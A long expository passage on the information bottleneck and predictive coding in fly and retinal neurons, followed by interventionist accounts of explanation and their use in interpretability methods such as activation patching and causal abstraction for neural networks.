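Efficient coding, proposed by Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow in the 1950s, is an older explanation of why neurons encode stimuli as they do. Sending signals uses energy and capacity is limited, so a sensory system should send as little redundant information as possible. The eye clearly needs to do this, because its light receptors outnumber the ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, by about 100 to 1 (Salisbury 2018, *Is the Retina Optimized for Prediction?*). Under infomax, a version of efficient coding, neurons maximise I(X;T), the total information about the stimulus, within limits such as their firing rate.

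Efficient coding has had successes, many of them in H1, a neuron in the fly's brain that responds to horizontal motion. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby, 2007) reviews several. H1's spikes provide at least half as much information about the stimulus as their entropy allows. When the range of speeds in the stimulus changes, the cell rescales its response by the factor that transmits the most information.

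They also point out that the theory gives every bit the same value, although some facts about the world matter more to a fly than others. The bottleneck penalises I(X;T) instead of maximising it, and rewards information about a separate variable Y. A neuron can then be efficient by ignoring most of its input, as long as the ignored part carries little information about Y. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how well Y is chosen.

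### Sorting spike patterns and cells

The bottleneck can help describe a neural code without any claim about what the code is for. X is the spike pattern, Y is the stimulus, and T is a group of patterns. Suppose the four inputs in the earlier example are spike patterns, and Y = 1 means the scene is moving right. The patterns that indicate rightward motion with probabilities of 90% and 80% can share a group with almost no loss of information about the direction of motion, so they are close to synonyms.

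The experimenter does not have to decide beforehand whether the number of spikes or their timing matters. If two patterns have the same number of spikes but follow different motions, the method keeps them apart. Elad Schneidman and colleagues used it in 2001 to compile such a dictionary for H1. According to Kackar's summary in *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023), the code was highly compressible, meaning that the neuron was sensitive to only a few features of the stimulus, and this was true in different flies.

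Schneidman, Bialek and Berry used the same approach to classify cells in *An Information Theoretic Approach to the Functional Classification of Neurons*. They grouped salamander ganglion cells so that a cell's group captures most of what distinguishes its responses from those of other cells. They did not need a measure of how similar two stimuli or two responses are, the advantage Tishby and colleagues had claimed for the bottleneck over rate-distortion theory.

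In these uses, T is a product of the analysis, so the fly need not have anything that corresponds to the groups. A different set of stimuli could also produce different groups.

### Why the future might be the target

A more ambitious use of the bottleneck proposes a single Y for all sensory systems. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a series of observations:

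I(past; future) = H(past) + H(future) − H(past, future).

Suppose each day is either wet or dry, with equal probability overall, and the weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.9. A record of 100 days has an entropy of 47.4 bits, but it contains only 0.531 bits of information about all the days to come, because the earlier days add nothing once the last day is known. A record of fair coin tosses contains no information about future tosses. If the coin's bias is unknown, the information grows with the number of tosses N, roughly as ½ log₂ N, because each toss improves the estimate of the bias. After 1,000 tosses it is about 5 bits, apart from a constant, while the record can have an entropy of nearly 1,000 bits. In general, the predictive information becomes a vanishing fraction of the record's entropy as the record gets longer, so a system that isolates it can discard almost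 all the rest.

The argument that animals should isolate it has four steps, which Bialek and colleagues set out in their 2007 paper:

1. Acting takes time, so an action pays off in the world as it will be, and only information about the future can improve it.
2. Achieving a given average payoff requires some minimum number of bits about the future.
3. An animal can get those bits only from past observations, and every bit it stores about the past costs energy and tissue.
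4. An animal that gets the best payoff for its resources should therefore store the bits about the past that reveal the most about the future.

The last step is the bottleneck problem, with the past as X and the future as Y. Bialek and colleagues call it a conjecture, and it does not follow from the other three. According to the first step, information must be predictive to be valuable, but predictive bits can still differ in value. Suppose the light is either dim or bright and stays the same from one moment to the next with probability 0.95, while a predator is either on the left or right and stays there with probability 0.9. Storing either fact takes 1 bit, but the light level provides more information about the next moment. The principle therefore favours storing the light level, even though storing the predator's side would keep the animal alive.

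One could make the predator's position the target instead, and the mathematics would work equally well. But the theory would then need a separate account of what matters to each species, which the appeal to prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. The general version also has the advantage of treating filtering and learning, which biologists usually regard as different tasks, as solutions to the same problem. For a random signal buried in noise, Bialek and colleagues show that the most predictive summary of the past is the filter that best separates the signal from the noise. For repeated draws from a distribution with unknown parameters, it is the best estimate of those parameters.

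### Measuring information about the future

Testing the hypothesis on a neuron requires measuring how much its spikes reveal about a stimulus that has not yet appeared. Experimenters usually measure information about a stimulus by repeating it many times and seeing which features of the response recur. Bialek and colleagues applied this method to future stimuli by generating many different sequences of motion that all converge on the same sequence at time zero. If the responses before time zero already differ between one future sequence and another, they contain information about what is coming.

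They mounted a blowfly on a motor, rotated it along 90 such paths to each of nine futures, and recorded from H1. The spikes leading up to time zero provided somewhat more than 1 bit about the future. Part of this information is explained by the rotation speed's correlation time τ of 50 milliseconds, since a cell that encodes the current direction also provides information about the direction a moment later.

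For comparison, they calculated the most that any system could know. Perfect and immediate knowledge of the current speed would give infinite information about the next instant, so they assumed that the eye updates its view only every Δt seconds. The limit is then

½ log₂ [ 1 / (1 − exp(−2Δt/τ)) ] bits,

which is 0.8 bits for Δt = 10 milliseconds and 1.4 to 1.6 bits for 3 to 4 milliseconds. With a Δt of 3 to 4 milliseconds, H1 was always within a factor of two of the information curve. But they chose those values to match the predictive information they had measured, so the curve was not fully independent of the data. They also assumed that each spike adds its own information independently. They called the result preliminary and declined to plot theory and experiment on the same graph.

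### Groups of cells in the salamander retina

The main test came from Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*. They laid pieces of retina from larval tiger salamanders on an array of 252 electrodes and identified 49 ganglion cells in one experiment and 53 in another. A screen showed the retina a dark horizontal bar on a lighter background. The bar moved back and forth as if a spring tied it to the centre while random kicks disturbed it. At each time step δ, its position x and velocity v changed as follows:

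x → x + vδ,

v → (1 − Γδ)v − ω²xδ + a random kick.

Here Γ is the damping, which makes the effect of the bar's earlier velocity fade, and ω sets the stiffness of the spring. The values were Γ = 20 per second and ω = 2π × 1.5 per second. Because the bar has inertia, its motion is partly predictable even though the kicks are not.

Activity in a window of 1/60 of a second was most informative about where the bar had been 80 milliseconds earlier, because the retina takes time to process what it receives. The activity also provided some information about where the bar would be later. As with the fly, this is expected for an object with inertia, so Palmer and colleagues compared the amount of information with what the best possible code would provide.

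They could calculate this limit exactly. The bar's current position and velocity contain all the information the past provides about its future, and both are Gaussian. The best code is therefore the solution that Chechik and colleagues had derived, with the current position and velocity as X and their values one step later as Y. The limit depends only on the bar's motion and how many bits a code stores, but how close a code comes to it depends on how the code divides those bits between position and velocity. Palmer and colleagues give an example in which a code stores 0.42 bits about the present state. It retains 0.40 bits about the state 1/60 of a second later if it describes the position more accurately, but only 0.18 bits if it describes the velocity more accurately.

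They then showed the retina 30 futures, each with 100 different pasts. They measured the information about the future from responses just before the paths converged, and the information about the past from the repeated section, in which every trial showed the same motion.

One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits of information about the past. A code that stores this amount can carry at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the group carried 0.98 (±0.39) of that maximum. For times further in the future, the group's information fell along with the limit, within the errors. Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group close to the limit, though not every group was close. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2015), the published version, makes this claim about "nearly every cell".

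The error is large enough that a true ratio of 0.6 would also fit the measurement for the five-cell group, and a ratio above 1 is impossible. Searching for good groups makes this worse. A population of 53 cells has 270,725 possible five-cell groups that include a given cell. Among many noisy estimates, some will lie near the limit by chance, even if the typical group is well below it. Palmer and colleagues reply that a random group has no reason to be optimal, because the brain determines which cells are read together. That is fair, but nobody recorded which groups the salamander's brain reads.

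The curve also has a point for every amount of storage, so a group that stores 0.11 bits can be as close to it as one that stores ten times more. The theory does not predict how much a retina should store. Explaining that amount would require knowing β, which sets how many extra bits the animal should store to gain one more bit of prediction. A group near the limit therefore wastes few of its bits, but it can still predict the bar's motion rather poorly.

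### The same test in rats, with two kinds of motion

Salisbury repeated the experiment on rat retinas and showed each retina two versions of the moving bar. In the first, the damping and spring frequency were the same as in the salamander study. In the second, the bar kept its velocity for longer and swung around the centre more slowly. He measured 1,000 randomly chosen groups of four cells.

| | First kind of motion | Second kind of motion |
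|---|---|---|
| Damping Γ | 20 per second | 4 per second |
| Spring frequency | 1.5 per second | 0.67 per second |
| Information about the past | Higher | Lower |
| Information about the future | Lower | Higher |
| Position in relation to the limit | Well short | Just below |
| Median delay at which activity best indicates position | 100 milliseconds | 67 milliseconds |

Selecting groups at random answers part of the objection about searching for good ones, because typical groups were near the limit with the second kind of motion. They were not near it with the first kind, which shows that groups can fail the test. Salisbury also found individual groups that reached the limit with the second motion but not with the first.

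This conflicts with the salamander result, in which Palmer and colleagues found near-optimal groups using the same damping and spring frequency. The two experiments differed in species, the animals' age, the screen's refresh rate and whether the bar was dark or light. Any of these differences could contribute to the conflict, as could the method of choosing groups.

Salisbury interprets this to mean that evolution has tuned the retina to natural motion. He tracked objects in films of ants, bees, geese, plants in the wind and flowing water, and found that their velocities stay correlated for at least 100 milliseconds. The second kind of motion is closer to this than the first, in which the bar loses most of its velocity within about 50 milliseconds.

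The interpretation is reasonable, but the films are only a rough guide to what a rat sees. A fixed camera recorded them, so they leave out the motion produced by a rat's head and eyes. Natural velocities also included far more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce, while the artificial bar's motion was Gaussian. Salisbury notes that animals in different niches may be tuned to different motions.

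A simple model suggests another explanation. Many ganglion cells respond positively to light at one delay and negatively at a longer one. For a moving bar, the difference between two delayed positions indicates velocity, so a cell that weights the positive part more heavily in effect adds some velocity to the position, as one would to estimate where the bar is now. Salisbury found that one fixed filter of this form has no delay for the second kind of motion and a noticeable delay for the first. Because the filter is fixed, this change comes entirely from the stimulus, although he does not rule out that real cells adapt as well.

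How close a cell comes to the limit therefore depends on both the cell and the stimulus. An experimenter may be able to make a cell with a fixed filter look nearly optimal with one motion and wasteful with another. A nearly optimal result is evidence of design only if the animal's ancestors encountered that motion and nothing else explains the filter. Efficient coding may be another explanation, because a filter that subtracts earlier input also removes redundancy over time.

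Salisbury describes a possible way to tell the theories apart. In predictive coding, which is a form of efficient coding despite its name, the retina subtracts what it can predict and transmits only the errors. If the light receptors became slower, such a retina would send the same messages, only later. Under the bottleneck, the best features to transmit would change, because a longer delay makes some features useless for prediction. Comparing animals or conditions with different delays would test the design claim more directly than another measurement of closeness to the curve.

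In a conference abstract, *Predictive information as an organization principle for both sensory and cortical circuitry*, Wang, Segev and colleagues (2018) extend the hypothesis from single cells to the wiring of circuits. They use detailed simulations of the fly's visual system and of mammalian cortex, with evasive manoeuvres as the behaviour that prediction has to guide. They report that the principle helps explain the role of specific features of these circuits. Because the circuits are reconstructions, their results are evidence about what such wiring could do.

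### Whether the brain can read the information

All these measurements depend on knowledge that no brain has. The experimenters knew the exact path of the bar, the moment of convergence and, after hours of recording, the probability of every spike pattern. A neuron that receives the spikes cannot use their information without the right rule for interpreting them, just as a visitor cannot read the barometer correctly without knowing that someone has swapped the words on its dial. The term neural "code" can easily hide this, because it suggests a receiver that already has the rule.

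Palmer and colleagues note that the brain has access to a stimulus only through spikes. They therefore changed the target, Y, from the bar's future to the retina's own activity a moment later, which a downstream neuron could eventually observe.

They then asked how much of the predictive information a single hypothetical neuron could capture. The neuron receives input from four ganglion cells, which produce 16 possible patterns, and responds to each pattern with a spike or silence. That allows 65,536 rules, few enough to test them all. Across 150 groups of four cells responding to a film of fish in a tank, the best rule captured an average of 82% of the predictive information. A neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold did almost as well. In Dubois and colleagues' terms, a very simple decoder could use most of the information.

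The rules that carried more information about the retina's future activity also carried more about the film, though nobody had used the film to choose them. With the moving bar, some of the best rules responded to long stretches of constant velocity. This supports the idea that a brain could discover motion by learning to predict its own input. But the experimenters found the best rule by exhaustive search, and the neuron that applies it is hypothetical.

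Learning rules could replace the search. In *Learning to make external sensory stimulus predictions using internal correlations*, Sederberg, MacLean and Palmer (2018) reason that downstream circuits must have access to the retina's predictive information, and argue that they could in principle learn to read it from correlations within the retina's activity. In *A Spiking Neuron as Information Bottleneck*, Buesing and Maass (2010) had already derived a learning rule for a single neuron from the bottleneck objective. A neuron receives thousands of inputs but has only one output, so it has to discard nearly all the information it receives. The rule adjusts the neuron's connection strengths to lose as little relevant information as possible.

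In most models of learning in the brain, a connection changes according to the activity of the sending and receiving cells. The bottleneck rule adds a third factor, a signal that carries the relevance variable Y. The rule is plausible because experimenters have observed changes in real connections that depend on three factors. In simulations, a neuron following the rule learned to extract the parts of its input that predict future input.

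The rule belongs to a series. Klampfl, Legenstein and Maass proposed a more complicated one in *Spiking Neurons Can Learn to Solve Information Bottleneck Problems*. In *Simplified Rules and Theoretical Analysis for Information Bottleneck Optimization and PCA*, Buesing and Maass (2008) then derived a simpler rule, mainly by treating the neuron as approximately linear, and found that it did about as well on common test problems. They suggest that the third signal could come from another sense, from feedback about the body's position, or from higher brain areas.

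With these models, anatomists and physiologists can investigate the choice of Y by finding out which signals reach a neuron's connections while those connections are changing. The models also help explain how a cell could approach the information curve without anyone designing it to. But showing that a rule would work if neurons followed it is weak evidence that they do follow it. Recordings of retinas in a dish also cannot show whether the animal uses the predictive information. Testing that requires experiments that change the neurons' activity and observe behaviour.

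## Explaining a system by intervening on its parts

One such experiment would be to silence some of a salamander's ganglion cells and check whether the animal still catches moving prey. If it missed more often, the cells would matter for hunting, however much information their spikes carry about the future. Neuroscientists were doing experiments like this long before anyone measured information in spikes. People who study artificial networks now do the same, with much finer control.

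### What makes an intervention explanatory

Woodward (1997) proposed that an explanation shows how an outcome depends on other things in a way that would support manipulation. Woodward (2003) developed this idea into a general theory of causation and explanation. For Woodward, the manipulation need not be practical, but the stated relation must correctly describe what would happen if someone carried it out. The relation must also be invariant, meaning it links changes in one thing to changes in another and continues to hold under interventions. By this standard, air pressure helps to explain a storm, but a barometer's reading does not.

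As in the barometer example, an intervention must fix the suspected cause from outside and affect the outcome only through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that whatever causes the intervention must not affect the outcome by another route, and that the outcome's other causes must stay unchanged, except those on the path through the suspected cause. Software that overwrites one unit of an artificial network meets these conditions almost automatically, but a surgeon's knife or an injected chemical may also affect neighbouring cells.

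The conditions refer to causes, so the theory cannot reduce causation to anything simpler. It can still be informative, because an experimenter can know how the intervention works before knowing whether the suspected cause affects the outcome.

Woodward's account covers relations between variables. Deciding which parts of a brain or machine belong to the mechanism behind one of its abilities requires a further criterion, which the philosopher Carl Craver supplied in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Under his criterion, mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes how the system performs, and making the system perform changes what the part does. Suppose that damaging a group of neurons makes a rat lose its way in a maze, and that putting the rat in the maze makes those neurons more active. Those neurons meet both conditions, so they belong to the mechanism.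 The brain's oxygen supply meets only the first, so it is a background condition rather than a component. Cutting it off stops the rat, but it stays much the same whether the rat is navigating or resting.

The second half of the criterion is less strict than it looks. Navigating partly consists of the activity of those neurons, so nobody can change the navigation without changing its parts. In practice, experimenters change the task and record the neurons, so they observe the part rather than intervene on it.

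### From silencing a part to testing a hypothesis

Ablation is the simplest method, and its counterpart in neuroscience is the lesion, in which injury or surgery destroys part of the brain. A network that adds three digits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, might have one hidden unit that holds x₁ + x₂ and another that holds x₃, and output their sum. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, it gives 6. Ablating the first unit by setting it to zero lowers the output to 3. Setting it instead to 9, its average over all possible inputs, raises the output to 12. Both results show that the output depends on the unit, but the effects are in opposite directions, and neither result shows what the unit represents.

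Activation patching copies a part's activity from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Here the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is, say, (4, 1, 6). The first unit's activity on the source is 5, and copying this value into the base run makes the output 5 + 3 = 8. In language models, researchers repeat this for many parts, one at a time, to see which ones affect an answer.

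Optogenetic stimulation is the nearest counterpart in neuroscience. Experimenters genetically modify chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. They can add activity as well as remove it, but they have much more difficulty reproducing, cell by cell, the pattern that another stimulus would have caused. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) cite this difference in *Causal Abstraction* as a reason for optimism about artificial networks.

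Patching tests a whole hypothesis when the experimenter predicts the output beforehand. Let M be a simple causal model that first computes a partial sum, P = x₁ + x₂, and then adds x₃. If P takes its value from the source and x₃ keeps its value from the base, M gives (4 + 1) + 3 = 8. The network also gave 8, as it should if its first unit holds P. Geiger and colleagues call this operation an interchange intervention.

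The table compares this network, the tidy one, with two others that add equally well but arrange the computation differently. The last column covers all pairs of base and source inputs, with every digit equally likely.

| Network | Its two hidden units | What the experimenter copies | Output (M predicts 8) | Agreement with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | x₁ + x₂ and x₃ | First unit | 8 | 100% |
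| Regrouped | x₁ and x₂ + x₃ | First unit | 9 | 10% |
| Mixed | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | First unit | 11 | 10% |
| Mixed | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | Half the sum of the two units | 8 | 100% |

The last column is the interchange intervention accuracy. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(b; T ← T(s)) = M(b; P ← P(s)) ],

where N is the network and T is the part of it that supposedly holds P. The arrow means that the quantity on the left takes the value it has on the source. The bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, nothing changes, and the formula reduces to how often N and M agree on ordinary inputs. All three networks agree with M on every ordinary input, so only the interchange test separates them.

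No single unit of the mixed network holds the partial sum, but half the sum of its two units equals it. The experimenter converts the activity into new coordinates, swaps one coordinate and converts back. For real networks, distributed alignment search finds suitable coordinates by adjusting a rotation of the activity until swaps produce the outputs that M predicts.

Causal abstraction is the exact relation that this accuracy approximates. It needs a translation τ from the network's states to the values of M's variables, and a matching rule ω that pairs each intervention on the network with one on M. M is a causal abstraction of N if

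τ(state of N after i) = state of M after ω(i)

for every permitted intervention i, and if the permitted interventions on N cover all those on M. In other words, one can intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the model, with the same result. The first unit of the regrouped network cannot satisfy this, because it has the same activity for inputs that start 1, 2 and 1, 5, although their partial sums are 3 and 6.

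Geiger and colleagues show that every such translation consists of ignoring some of the network's variables, grouping others into one, and merging values that the simple model doesn't need to distinguish. They also allow the relation to hold approximately, which is what researchers usually find.

### Results on language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare these methods on the same tasks and models. One of its two tracks concerns circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts and connections thought to carry out a task. In a typical task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

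To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside it with activity from a contrasting input. They then measure m, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the contrasting one, and calculate

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)].

If the gap is 4 for the full model, −4 when everything has been replaced and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. A method's score is the area between f = 1 and the curve of f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. A perfect method scores 0, and circuits chosen at random scored about 0.7.

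The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of running the model separately for each one. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, it scored 0.00 on the sentence task and on arithmetic, 0.14 on simple multiple-choice questions and 0.22 on harder science questions. Circuits with less than a tenth of the connections cover only a tenth of the range over which the area is measured, so they barely affect the score, and a score near zero does not mean that a tiny circuit suffices.

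Patching each connection exactly did not always beat the estimates. It scored 0.02 on the sentence task with the small model GPT-2, but 0.49 with Qwen-2.5. On a small network whose true circuit Mueller and colleagues knew, it ranked the right connections worse than chance (0.28, where chance is 0.5), while two of the gradient methods scored 0.71 and 0.81. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because it is slow, which forced them to use too few examples. Exact patching also measures connections one at a time, and the effect of removing several together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

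The other track tests whether a model contains a particular variable. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one from the units column to the tens. If a language model does the same, replacing that one with the zero carried in 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed variable is the position of the correct answer in the list. The table gives interchange intervention accuracies at the best layer.

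| What the method swaps | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carried digit, Gemma-2 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (distributed alignment search) | 96% | 93% | 37% | 66% |
| Selected single neurons | 76% | 66% | 45% | 64% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 57% | 66% | 46% | 60% |
| The layer's whole activity at one word | 69% | 69% | 36% | 46% |

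A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features without being given the hypothesis, then rewrites a layer's activity as a mixture of a few of them. Its features were no better than ordinary neurons here, although researchers had hoped they would correspond more closely to concepts. The learned directions had an advantage because their training used the causal model's predictions.

The answer position is a good description of how these models handle multiple-choice questions, at least on this dataset, which has only about 100 training examples, but the carried digit does not describe well how they add. Llama-3.1 got 95% of the additions right, and Mueller and colleagues excluded the examples it got wrong, so mistakes in arithmetic cannot explain the low accuracy. The experiment does not show whether the model adds in some other way or represents the carried digit in a place or form that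 none of these methods examined.

### Activity that never occurs, and parts that fill in

Setting a unit to zero can put a network into a state that no input produces. If a unit's activity always lies between 5 and 7, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the resulting errors may have little to do with what the unit normally does. Optogenetic stimulation has the same problem when it makes many neurons fire in unison. In networks, the usual remedy is to replace the unit's activity with activity recorded from a real input. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers prefer this method because each part then takes only values it actually reaches.

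This makes the value of each part natural, but not necessarily the combination of values. Suppose a fourth network computes x₁ + x₂ in two separate units, then adds x₃ to the larger result to get its output. The two units agree on every ordinary input. Copying 5 into one while the other stays at 3 creates a combination that no input would produce, although each unit could take either value on some input.

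The same redundant network shows how a backup can hide an effect. Setting one of the duplicate units to zero leaves the output for 1, 2 and 3 at 6, so the unit appears irrelevant. Copying a larger partial sum into it changes the output as predicted, but copying in a smaller one has no effect. Over all pairs of inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy is 53% when intervening on that unit alone and 100% when intervening on both units at once.

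Real networks have backups too. Kevin Wang and colleagues found some among GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between words, when they studied the sentence task. When the heads that usually supply the name stop working, other heads take over part of the job. One reply is to intervene on groups of parts, but the number of groups grows quickly. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger groups to test them all.

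*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying mistake as treating a sufficient cause as a necessary one. If patching a part changes an answer, the part can control the answer, but another part might control it just as well. The paper recommends patching in both directions. Copying a part's activity from a successful run into a failed one tests whether the part is enough to restore the right answer, and doing the reverse tests whether the right answer depends on that part.

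They also regard necessity as a claim about what would have happened on one particular input, which they think is largely impossible to verify from averages over many inputs. This seems too pessimistic for a noiseless artificial network, because anyone with the weights can run the same input again with one part silenced and see the result. Verification is still difficult when the claim concerns a concept, such as honesty, because the experimenter needs to know which change in activity would alter only the model's honesty.

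### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standard tests single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and one output, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

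They looked for circuits that still compute exclusive-or perfectly after everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit of a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose values fit the unit's activity. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

Méloux and colleagues' other search started from two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second. They looked for groups of units that could hold the intermediate results, and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test could not show which one the network used or where.

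Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Of all the networks that yielded an explanation, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

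These counts include many explanations that differ only slightly. Also, a circuit that computes exclusive-or after the rest of the network has been deleted may not drive the output when the network is intact. Exclusive-or is also unusually simple, with only four input combinations to get right. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four logic gates at once, so fewer explanations might fit a language model's richer behaviour. But they are right that someone would have to demonstrate this.

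They discuss several replies. A pragmatist could accept many explanations, provided each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to control it. Someone who wants a single explanation could prefer the smallest circuit, but one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm, and in their experiments choosing the simplest still left more than one explanation. They see promise in a stricter test that also requires an explanation to account for the units it leaves out, and in checking each explanation against several independent criteria.

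The wording of published claims matters here, because "the circuit" implies that there is only one. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, using a model that refuses harmful requests as an example:

- Someone who can predict refusals from a layer's activity knows that the layer carries information about refusal.
- Someone who changes the activity and sees more refusals knows that the change has this effect under the tested conditions.
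- Someone who finds a change that would have made the model refuse one particular prompt knows something about that prompt.

None of these establishes that the layer is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new ways of tricking the model. Similarly, adding a fixed pattern to a layer may reliably make a model more polite. This shows that the pattern can be used to control politeness, but it may still mix several concepts, and the model may not use it when it is polite without the added pattern.

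Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable experiments, and their count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a section on the assumptions its tests needed to identify a cause. A second check, in which two people coded 30 papers, also found no such section, although other counts varied with the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, stress-test at least one, and explain what would follow if an assumption failed.

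### When the mapping does the work

The mixed network from the earlier table passed the test for a partial sum with 100% agreement, but its first unit already holds the total of all three digits. The output copies that unit and does not depend on the second. In the test, the experimenter converts the activity into new coordinates, swaps the partial sum and converts back. Converting back writes a new total into the first unit, so the experimenter's arithmetic, rather than the network, arguably did the final addition.

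One could also reply that single units have no special status, because a change of axes turns the mixed network into the tidy one, and the two differ only in how they are described. Méloux and colleagues recount a similar dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics warned that its swaps may activate normally dormant pathways, and defenders answered that the resulting explanations can still be used to predict and control what the model does.

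The problem becomes much worse if the conversion can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity in each layer, and that some activity in each layer leads to each possible output. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible conversion can recover the inputs from the activity, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce activity that leads to that output.

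Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One was an untrained Pythia language model with random weights. With a flexible conversion, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves the sentence task. They measured this accuracy on examples not used to train the conversion, so testing on held-out examples is not enough to prevent such false matches. For one of their hypotheses about a simpler network, accuracy never got far above 50% even with the flexible conversion, probably because the conversion was still not flexible enough.

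Restricting the conversion restores some of the test's value. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear conversion came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. More flexible conversions matched the algorithm earlier in training, and the most flexible one matched it almost perfectly throughout training. Comparing a trained network with a random one under the same conversion is therefore an informative control. Testing the conversion on names absent from its training data is another, since the theorem does not guarantee that it will work on unfamiliar inputs.

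Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear form, which a search limited to linear conversions would miss. They know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers who train probes have faced the same choice for years without settling it.

### A microprocessor with missing transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. They simulated, transistor by transistor, the chip that ran several early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours, then removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games would still start.

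Some removals stopped every game, some stopped none, and a smaller group stopped only one, such as Donkey Kong. No transistor in the chip is dedicated to that game. The transistors make up general-purpose components, such as circuits for adding numbers, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation. A neuroscientist who saw these results might report a set of "Donkey Kong transistors", which would be a badly misleading description of the chip even though each removal was a proper intervention with a real effect.

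Craver's criterion would not have prevented the mistake. A transistor that the game needs also changes its activity when the game runs, so it counts as part of the mechanism. The description "Removing this transistor stops only Donkey Kong" lacks invariance in Woodward's sense, because it would become false if someone loaded a fourth game that used the same operation.

A stronger intervention could test what a group of transistors does. An engineer who suspected that the group adds two numbers could replace the signals on its input wires with signals recorded at another moment, then check whether the output wires gave the new sum. The result would hold for any program that used the adder. But she would first have to guess that the group adds, and removing transistors one at a time gives little hint of that.

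## Cases where carrying information and doing work come apart

Removing transistors reveals little about what they compute, and recording activity cannot show whether anything depends on that activity. A network with three hidden units is small enough that we can demonstrate both limitations exactly.

### Two networks with the same record

Two networks receive the same input, which consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, each coded as +1 or −1. The target Y is A. In both networks, hidden units U1 and U2 copy A, and U3 copies B. The first network's output copies U1 and the second's copies U2, so both give the right answer for every input.

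In each network, the hidden layer carries 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the target, so the two layers are at the same point in the information plane. U1 and U2 each carry 1 bit about the target and 1 bit about the output, and U3 carries no information about either. Every other information measure also matches, because both networks have the same full record of inputs, hidden activity and outputs. This record has four equally likely rows, and more data would only repeat them.

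Suppose an experimenter flips U1, so that it is −1 when A is +1 and +1 when A is −1. The first network gets every answer wrong and the second still gets every answer right. Flipping U2 instead does the reverse.

Training with the bottleneck objective would not show which copy matters either. The penalty on I(X;T) discourages the layer from storing B, which adds 1 bit to I(X;T) but no relevant information. The duplicate does not increase the penalty, because U1 and U2 together store the same single bit as U1 alone. A perfectly compressed layer could therefore still contain a unit that has no effect on the output.

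### What interventions overlook

In a third network, the output is the sign of U1 + U2, and a coin toss decides when the sum is zero. The table shows how often each network is right after various changes. A coin toss also decides the output of the first two networks when it would otherwise be zero.

| Change to the hidden layer | Output copies U1 | Output copies U2 | Output is the sign of U1 + U2 |
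|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| U1 set to zero | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| U1 flipped | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| U1 and U2 both set to zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| U3 set to zero or flipped | 100% | 100% | 100% |

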